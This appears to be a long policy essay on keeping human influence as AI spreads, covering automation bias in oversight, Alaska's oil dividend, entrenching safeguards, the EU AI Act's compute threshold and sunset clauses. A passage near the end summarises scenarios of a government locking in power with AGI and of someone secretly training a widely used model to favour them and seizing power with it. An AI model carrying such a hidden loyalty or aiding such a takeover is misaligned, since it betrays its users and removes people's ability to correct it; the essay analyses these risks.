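*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires the overseer of a high-risk system to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and be able to override or stop it. The overseer must also watch for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Having a person present does not satisfy the duty if that person cannot override the system. The Union has postponed these rules until December 2027, so until then contracts between companies will mostly determine whether overseers can actually do these things.

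*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether oversight corrects a biased system. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a lender. They used the results to train a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and a "fair" AI, which ignored both. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between pairs of these people as if hiring them or lending to them. Some had no AI advice, and the others had advice from one of the two systems. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

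The warning made no apparent difference. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased, and that their oversight did not stop the generic AI from discriminating. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own views on fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

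The professionals did not follow the AI blindly. Choosing between two applicants by coin toss would match the AI's choice about half the time, and the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. They kept some influence over the decisions but did not use it to remove the bias. Oversight can therefore preserve human influence without making decisions fairer.

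Medical studies show a stronger tendency to accept the machine's answer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance, though the AI may have prevented other errors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a review by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a similar study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. Their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were.

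Overseers also need authority. EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system in case it turns out to be right. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades after COVID-19 cancelled exams, and around 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Students protested, and the political pressure led ministers to restore the teachers' grades within a week.

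Oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare specialists who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice, but it also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and repeated use. An agency could test its own overseers by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

The results might weaken the case for human review. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. Officials correct 150 of these errors but also wrongly overturn 190 correct decisions, so the total rises to 540. A minister who wanted to save money could use those figures to justify abolishing the review. A right to a human decision therefore needs supporters who value it even when it makes decisions slower or slightly less accurate, perhaps because they want officials who can refuse an unjust order or explain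 themselves to a court.

### Paying citizens from AI profits

If AI did most work, people could still receive income from shares, public funds or government payments. *Moore's Law for Everything*, a 2021 essay by Sam Altman of OpenAI, proposed that large American companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares and that landowners pay a similar tax in cash. Every adult would receive a distribution of money and shares. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggested a voluntary version in which AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits that exceeded a set fraction of the world's economic output.

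No company yet earns enough to trigger the windfall promise, so it is easy to make now, but nobody depends on it. A company that became that rich could also afford to fight or renegotiate its promise. A fund that paid people every year, as Alaska's has since 1982, would gain defenders much sooner.

### How Alaska's dividend gained defenders and lost ground

Alaska received $900 million from a sale of oil leases in 1969 and spent it within a few years. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. Politicians could spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Governor Jay Hammond feared they would still find ways to raid the fund, so he wanted every resident to have a personal reason to object. The state paid its first annual dividend, $1,000 a person, in 1982.

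This was designed path dependence, though it wasn't called that. The constitution made the principal hard to spend from the start. The dividend then entrenched support for the fund, because residents came to expect it each autumn and could see where it came from. Support also grew with the population, since children qualified for the dividend and newcomers did too after a full calendar year in the state. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings, after paying dividends, to balance its budget, and about 83 per cent said no.

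The collapse of oil prices in 2014 tested the dividend. Alaska had abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and now had a deficit of billions of dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each person received $1,022 instead of around $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend had no special protection, so the legislature had to approve the money each year and the governor could veto it. A 2018 law allowed the state to draw about 5 per cent of the fund's value each year but did not settle how much should go to residents.

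Voters did react. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and back payments. The legislature refused to provide them, because it would have had to cut public services deeply or raise taxes. High oil revenue helped pay for a dividend of $3,284 in 2022, but in 2025 residents received only $1,000. That was the same amount as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled since then.

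Hammond's strategy worked better for the fund itself, which now holds more than $80 billion, than for the dividend. Once the government began to use the fund's earnings, schools, public employees and state contractors had a claim on the same money. People who would have paid more under an income tax also had a reason to prefer a smaller dividend. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10 per cent of a $40,000 income but only 1 per cent of a $400,000 income. The state House passed an income tax in 2017, but the Senate rejected it.

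Conditions in Alaska were unusually favourable. The dividend was universal and easy to recognise, and it had been in place for 34 years when Walker cut it, whereas voters had barely noticed the benefits of the Inflation Reduction Act. Alaskans also had full voting rights, and employers still needed their work. The case shows that a large group of beneficiaries can defeat a governor and still lose the money, although evidence from one small, oil-dependent state is not enough to establish what would happen elsewhere. A public AI fund would be safer if the constitution protected the payments as well as the principal.

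### Giving the state a reason to need people

Even a secure dividend might not preserve much influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that depending on payments from the state would give the state economic leverage over people. An obvious remedy is to keep the government dependent on taxes from its citizens. Norway, which has done this better than Alaska, puts its oil revenue into a fund, normally spends only about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year, and still taxes its citizens heavily.

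But Norwegians pay those taxes largely from wages, which AI might greatly reduce. Taxing a public dividend would not have the same effect. If the government paid everyone $30,000 and took back $6,000 in tax, citizens could not put pressure on it by refusing to pay, because it could send them $24,000 instead. The government would need its citizens only if they had money or skills that it could not easily get without them.

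Giving people their own shares in AI companies, as Altman suggested, might help. The companies would then pay citizens directly, and the government would have to tax the citizens to get some of that money. But people could sell their shares. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply, which helped a small group acquire much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but a later government might lift it when people needed money.

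A tax rule of this kind would also struggle to gain supporters. It could be locked into a constitution, but few people would campaign to keep paying a tax so that their government continued to depend on them. The cost would be as visible as that of a carbon tax, and the benefit much harder to see.

Human skill in public administration has more obvious defenders. A law might require a tax office to employ 500 trained assessors and let them decide a set share of cases. Their contracts and training would immediately make the policy somewhat hard to reverse. The assessors, their union and the colleges that taught them would then want it to continue, and private firms that hired former assessors might also come to value the training. Support would be less likely to spread to taxpayers, who would mainly notice the cost.

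Organisations sometimes restore old skills for their own protection. The United States Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. A tax office might want staff who could work during a cyberattack. But if the assessors only practised on old cases while software decided all the real ones, they would keep their skills but have no influence. To have influence, they need to make real decisions, including the decision to refuse an unlawful order.

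### When supporters lose their political weight

All these measures rely on policy feedback, in which a policy creates beneficiaries who then defend it. They can defend it because politicians and employers lose something by ignoring them, such as votes, taxes or work. Gradual disempowerment reduces that loss. The strategy therefore depends on the human influence it is meant to protect.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could defeat a policy that seems to be gaining strength. Suppose the number of people who actively support it grows by 10 per cent a year, while each person's political weight falls by 15 per cent. Effective support, the product of the two, changes each year by a factor of

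1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935.

It therefore falls by 6.5 per cent a year and halves in about ten years.

| Year | Number of supporters | Weight of each | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 161 | 44 | 71 |
| 10 | 259 | 20 | 51 |
| 15 | 418 | 9 | 36 |

Someone who counted only members or petition signatures would think the campaign was succeeding. But the number of supporters would have to grow by nearly 18 per cent a year to keep effective support constant, and no campaign can grow that fast for long without running out of people to recruit.

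The example leaves out the opponents. If their weight fell just as quickly, the balance between the two sides would not change. That might happen when both sides are groups of workers, but gradual disempowerment implies that companies with AI would gain weight as people lost it. A policy can also survive with weak support if nobody strongly wants to repeal it. For instance, a government would save very little money by replacing its senior judges with software, but it might save a great deal by replacing its clerks.

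### Acting while people still have leverage

The most natural reply is to adopt the policies now. People still do most of the work, pay most of the taxes and staff the security forces, so they have much more power to demand safeguards than they might have later. In the example, a government that waited five years would need more than twice as many supporters for the same effect.

Starting early does not stop the decline, though. If the policy needs effective support of at least 50 to survive, it would last about ten years. Starting with twice as many supporters would add only about ten more.

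Effective support can still grow if the policy also slows the loss of weight. With supporters increasing by 10 per cent a year, it grows as long as each person's weight falls by less than about 9 per cent a year. If weight fell by 5 per cent a year instead of 15, effective support would grow by 4.5 per cent a year. A dividend does little to slow the fall in weight. A rule that police forces must rely on human officers might do much more, since officers can refuse orders. Early action is therefore more useful when it keeps institutions dependent on people than when it only compensates people for no longer being needed.

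### Votes and property

Some kinds of power do not depend on work. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and a shareholder receives dividends without working for the company. If people kept these rights, each supporter's influence might level off well above zero.

Votes are the better protection, because they are equal and people cannot legally sell them, but even now they do not give everyone equal influence. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy proposals, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the opinions of average Americans had little independent effect on the outcome once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. That agreement might not last if a few people owned the AI companies and everyone else lived on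 public payments.

Votes also only have an effect if people or institutions act on the result. Alaskans elected a governor who promised full dividends, but the legislature still controlled the money. If a government automated its police and ministries and then lost an election, there would be fewer officials who could refuse to help it stay in office.

Property has a different weakness. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. English landowners were powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs, even though many landowners remained rich. Citizens who owned shares in today's AI companies might likewise lose power if new companies became more important. Broad funds that kept buying shares in new companies would reduce this risk, but owners would still need courts to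 enforce their rights.

### Institutions as defenders

Courts, unions, professional bodies and local governments might protect human influence more reliably than millions of individuals could. They have staff and money, and they can keep watching a policy after the public has lost interest. Courts already protect some people who have little political or economic power, such as prisoners. Judges would also have a strong self-interest in defending a constitutional right to a human judge.

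Institutions may not use their influence this way. British Columbia's municipalities gained money from the carbon tax but did not mount a prominent campaign to save it. A hospital that supports human diagnosis today might withdraw that support when it could save money by automating. Institutions can also stop representing people while keeping their names and legal powers. A union that used AI to negotiate and no longer needed active members might defend its own income rather than theirs.

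The best defenders of human influence would be institutions that still needed people and would lose their own authority if AI replaced those people. Juries are a good example, because a court cannot hold a jury trial without citizens. A government could apply the same principle by giving randomly chosen citizens the final vote on whether an agency may automate a class of decisions. The government would have to give these citizens independent advice, or they might simply approve what the agency's software recommended.

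### Income without influence

People could keep their income and still lose their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, permanent disempowerment can also occur despite material prosperity. For example, a citizen could receive a generous dividend but be unable to change who ran the fund, how much it paid or what the AI companies did.

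Income can still support influence, because people with savings can better afford to strike, sue a public agency or spend time on politics. A reliable dividend may therefore usefully supplement human-decision rights, particularly if recipients own the shares and can vote on how the companies behave. But it is a poor substitute for those rights, because recipients have no obvious way to respond if the government reduces the payments.

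Designed path dependence could probably preserve some human influence for a time, especially in courts and public agencies, which do not face foreign competition the way exporters do. Armed forces are the hardest case, because a country that kept soldiers in charge might fear losing a war to one that did not, and the policy's domestic supporters could not remove that fear.

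## The risk of entrenching the wrong policy

Any method that makes good safeguards hard to remove also makes bad ones hard to remove, as Levin and colleagues admit. Many of the American state climate policies they discuss won support by delaying or hiding costs, and they warn that such policies could legitimise low standards or even lock them in. They propose entrenching the policy first and raising the standard later. They say only that this has happened before, and leave the details to other researchers.

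A weak AI law could easily become hard to strengthen. Suppose a legislature requires a person to approve every automated dismissal, but lets that person approve one every 18 seconds. Software companies would sell approval screens, and lawyers would learn what evidence of approval satisfies a court. Employers might then oppose a stricter rule, because the existing one would protect them from lawsuits at almost no cost.

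Governments can also build support for a technology that turns out badly, as California did when its early subsidies paid for unreliable wind turbines. Levin and colleagues accept that nobody can always avoid this. They cite research by René Kemp and colleagues, who advised governments to encourage a general direction of change instead of choosing one technology. Germany, for example, paid for research into several designs of wind turbine. Similarly, a government that wanted better ways to inspect AI systems could fund several methods, because a law requiring the most promising method of 2026 might stay in force after that method stopped being useful.

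### Acting before anyone understands the technology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why such mistakes are hard to avoid. A society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know which changes to make. By the time the harm is obvious, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). In 1908, for example, a government could easily have altered the design of cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause.

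Under designed path dependence, policymakers should act early because early choices have so much influence. Collingridge gave nearly the opposite advice. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) reports that he wanted decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply. He therefore preferred many small power stations to a few huge ones, and projects with low fixed costs to those that would lose a lot of money if they failed.

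However, a technology can become entrenched while a government waits. Collingridge described how electricity planners built extra capacity in case demand grew, and demand then grew because consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply. AI could become entrenched in a similar way if students avoided careers they expected it to take over, and the resulting shortage of workers led firms to use it.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson compares the dilemma with forty years of experience and finds it less disabling than it sounds. Governments have often controlled new technologies well when the harm came from a familiar pollutant, or when a few competent organisations ran the whole system, as in civil aviation. They have done worse when the harm depended on how people responded to a technology, or when one name covered many activities. Parson gives AI as an example of a name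 that covers many activities, and gradual disempowerment also depends on how people respond. He concludes that governments may have to impose controls before they fully understand a risk, but must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them later.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off between durability and correction. Suppose a safeguard has a 60 per cent chance of suiting the technology, in which case it brings a benefit of 10 over a decade. Otherwise it does harm of 6. Locking it in for the whole decade is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6. If legislators can drop it halfway through, and always do so when it is harmful, the harm falls to 3 and the safeguard is worth 4.8. But lobbyists might also persuade them to drop a good safeguard. If the chance of that is *q*, the value falls to

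4.8 − 3*q*.

Locking in the safeguard is therefore better only if *q* is above 40 per cent. If the government were 90 per cent sure its safeguard was right, that threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, but few people could be that sure about a detailed rule for AI.

### A threshold that aged badly

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous behaviour. The amount of computation used in training was a reasonable guide to a model's abilities when legislators chose the figure, and developers could estimate it before training finished.

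In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it reported was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 from an earlier model, V3, which used 37 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) for each fragment of text and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment, so V3 needed roughly

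6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the one in California's SB 53. The further training that turned V3 into R1 used much less computing power than the first stage, so the total stayed below both thresholds.

The threshold did not cover R1 because developers had found other ways to improve their models. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes substantial gains from extra training after the main run and from letting models do more computation when answering questions. A count of training operations excludes the computation a model does when answering. The threshold may also eventually cover too many models, because cheaper chips will let more companies train unremarkable ones with 10²⁵ operations.

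The outdated figure did limited damage because the Act lets the European Commission change it and apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold. In California, only the legislature can change the figure. If either government had put its figure in a constitution, correcting it could have taken years.

Companies can also adapt to a fixed boundary. Parson notes that researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that AI companies could divide or rename a system so it no longer counts as high-risk. The paper documents no cases of this, but companies have an obvious incentive to do it.

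A wrong threshold can last even without special legal protection. In the 1930s the leading authority on lead exposure was Robert Kehoe, whose research the lead industry helped fund. Genus and Stirling report that his findings determined an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Letting experts set a threshold makes the threshold easier to change only if other experts can challenge those who set it.

### Binding people who had no say

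A rule that suits the technology may still restrain people who never agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson raised this objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison. "The earth belongs always to the living generation," he wrote, and he concluded that every law should expire after 19 years. By then, according to the mortality tables he used, half of the adults alive when the law passed would be dead. Madison replied that the living also inherit benefits, such as the independence their parents had borrowed money to win. He also feared that if every law expired, people would be unsure of their property and would fight over the new rules.

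The political theorist Jon Elster came to share some of Jefferson's doubts. His book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) suggested that a society might use a constitution to bind itself, much as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he was much more sceptical. Unlike Ulysses, the people who write a constitution mostly bind others, including their opponents, and may do it to protect their own advantages. They are also not necessarily calmer or wiser than the people they restrain, since many constitutions date from wars and revolutions.

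Levin and colleagues cite Elster on how a society can bind itself, but his doubts about the idea apply to their phrase "constrain our future selves". Many of the voters of 2050 were children in 2026 or had not been born, so a law passed in 2026 would bind people who had no say in it. A legislature might also pass an AI law in the weeks after a frightening accident, when legislators would be more tempted than usual to make it permanent and less able to judge whether they should.

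But inaction also restrains later generations. If a government lets its tax office lose every trained assessor, the voters of 2050 will inherit an office that can't work without its software, without having had a say in that either. People who value democracy therefore have reason to ask how much choice a policy leaves to later voters. A law that requires the office to keep training assessors leaves those voters more choice than a law that requires a particular program, even if both are equally hard to repeal.

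### When entrenchment could become permanent

Jefferson could at least assume that later generations would be able to overthrow a constitution they hated. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AI might take away that ability. He uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and predictably make the future better or worse. Such effects would amount to permanent lock-in, a state of the world that lasts for centuries or longer.

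Rulers have usually failed to make a society's values permanent because they die, their successors disagree with them, and officials reinterpret their instructions. MacAskill describes how a dominant government could use AGI to avoid these obstacles. It would train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in several places. If later versions of the AGI drifted, the government could reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about what the American constitution means.

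A government could achieve all this in stages. If it could hold power for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If a regime has a constant 5 per cent chance of losing power in each term, it will more likely than not have fallen by the end of its fourteenth term. But if it can halve that risk after every term, its chance of never losing power is about 90 per cent.

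Whoever holds power can use the tools of entrenchment. Hungary's governing party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, then wrote a constitution that required a two-thirds majority to change some laws, including parts of family and pension policy. Sahoo's proposal would use the same tool, requiring a supermajority to change prevention budgets. AI could give such a party much stronger tools. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a founder of the research group Formation Research, describes someone secretly training a widely used model to favour them, then seizing power with its help and using AI surveillance to prevent organised dissent.

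A commenter on that post objected that concentrated power need not be bad if the AI in charge had good values. The post's author agreed in principle but found it hard to say what a good version would look like. If people later decided that the AI's values were wrong, they would have no power to change them.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's earlier work, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that this will happen and is sceptical of scenarios in which one AI improves so fast that it takes over. He also objects that MacAskill's remedy would require a central power strong enough to halt change for a while. Such a power could entrench its own values while preventing others from entrenching theirs.

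A subsidy for solar panels or a training scheme for tax assessors is much easier to reverse than an AGI's control of the army. Such policies last only while people defend them, and those people can change their minds. But a government could make an ordinary safeguard more permanent by having AI enforce it. Suppose a law required police robots to refuse unlawful orders, and no later parliament could change how the robots interpreted "unlawful". The law might prevent a coup, but it would also give the people who first defined the word lasting power over everyone else. Human police officers can also refuse unlawful orders, but each generation of officers brings its own judgement about what is unlawful.

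### Rules that protect established companies

Many economists worry that early rules protect established companies and delay useful products. Complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales, but 10 per cent for one with $50 million.

The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, provides some evidence. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15 per cent within a week. Because websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, such as Google, the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of the apps that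 left may have misused people's data, but nobody can know which of the missing apps would have become valuable. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on AI governance, also finds examples of over-extension in early attempts to regulate online activity.

Designed path dependence could make this problem worse, because the companies that a rule shields from competition have a strong reason to defend it. Exempting small developers from the heaviest duties, as SB 53 does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a company that outgrows the exemption faces a sudden increase in costs.

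Delay can also lead to deaths. If a diagnostic system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a rule that delays it by two years results in 2,000 deaths, and the patients' families may never know that the system could have helped. This is a good argument against broad restrictions on AI in medicine or science. It is a much weaker argument against requiring human judges, which would not stop anyone from using AI to design a drug, although longer waits for decisions would still harm people.

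### Entrenching procedures instead of details

Governments could avoid many of these dangers by entrenching procedures and capacities while leaving technical details easy to change. They might protect elections, independent courts, review dates, the right to a human decision and a minimum of skilled staff, but let regulators revise computing thresholds and testing methods. This extends the advice Auld and colleagues drew from the pandemic about lasting goals and changeable rules.

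The European threshold might have caused less trouble under this approach. A lasting law could require independent testing of the most capable models, and a regulator could decide each year which models qualified. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* similarly recommends that institutions act on the best available evidence, state their uncertainties and revise their controls as they learn more.

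But a device that makes a rule easy to correct also gives someone a way to weaken it. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, gives opponents the most power. Suppose a law needs the agreement of two chambers and a president, and each has an 80 per cent chance of supporting the rule. If they decide independently, all three will agree to renew it only 51 per cent of the time. If the rule were permanent, all three would agree to repeal it less than 1 per cent of the time. The gap is smaller when one party controls all three, but a rule with a sunset clause still lapses if they do nothing.

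In 1994, the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Congress let the ban lapse in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans supported it. Congress also set expiry dates for several of the surveillance powers it created in 2001, but made most of them permanent in 2006. Intelligence agencies wanted those powers and could lobby for them. Sunset clauses therefore seem most likely to remove rules whose beneficiaries are scattered, as those of human-decision rights would be.

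| Device | If nobody acts | Who can use it to loosen a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Anyone able to block or delay renewal |
| Scheduled review | The rule continues unchanged | Legislators, if a majority uses the review to pass a weaker rule |
| Delegated threshold | The threshold stays the same | The agency, or the politicians who appoint its leaders |

Scheduled reviews are safer for a rule that protects scattered people, but legislators can ignore the reviews. Delegation allows much faster changes, which matters when a threshold can become outdated within a year. As Parson acknowledges, it also shifts power from elected legislators to technical experts. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the European Parliament or the member states' governments veto the Commission's changes to the threshold within a few months. Lazarus's idea of making a law harder to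 loosen than to tighten could provide further protection, but it makes sense only if people are confident that an overly weak rule would do more harm than an overly strict one.

Sunset clauses are more useful when they persuade reluctant parties to join. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a period such as 20 years unless legislators renew them. He cites Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to take part.

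Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, however, argues that some commitments have to be made early or not at all. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with all 100 units of some future resource. If each values a quantity by its square root, so that extra units matter less and less, the gamble is worth 5 to each country and an equal split is worth about 7.1. Both should agree to share now, but once one country is ahead, it has no selfish reason to agree. The article recommends limits on how much anyone can stake and a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. One reader replied that the stronger country might break its promise. A sunset clause would not help, because the deal would expire just when the weaker side needed it.

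### Procedures have winners too

A government that entrenches procedures still favours some results. The American constitution gives every state two senators and forbids depriving a state of its equal vote without its consent. This has helped less populous states for over two centuries. Wyoming has as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people. Similarly, MacAskill argues that giving the resources of outer space to whoever arrives first would favour the most powerful groups, while auctioning them would favour the richest.

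The safeguards for human influence also predictably benefit particular groups. A right to a human decision helps professionals whose jobs depend on it, and a minimum number of tax assessors helps the assessors' union. Someone who thinks AI will soon make fairer decisions than people do would reasonably see both as substantive policies.

Procedures still differ in how easily people can use them to undo a mistake. Voters who lose an election can win the next one and change the policies they dislike, sometimes including the voting rules. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority is much harder for voters to change, and a constitution that an AGI enforced forever would be impossible to change. A government that wanted to preserve human influence without imposing its own views on later generations would therefore entrench as little as possible, and only things that help people change everything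 else.

Human skill mostly meets that condition, but preserving it can lead to more errors. Suppose a tax office decides 10,000 cases a year and must leave 2,000 of them to people. If people get 5 per cent wrong and the software 2 per cent, the requirement causes 60 extra errors a year. If better software cuts its error rate to 0.5 per cent, the requirement causes 90. A later government might decide that this was too many and reduce the number of cases reserved for people, and the law should let it do so. But keeping assessors unnecessarily would be easier to correct than losing them by mistake, because the office could dismiss those it did not need within months, whereas it might take years to train new ones after the last experienced assessor had left.
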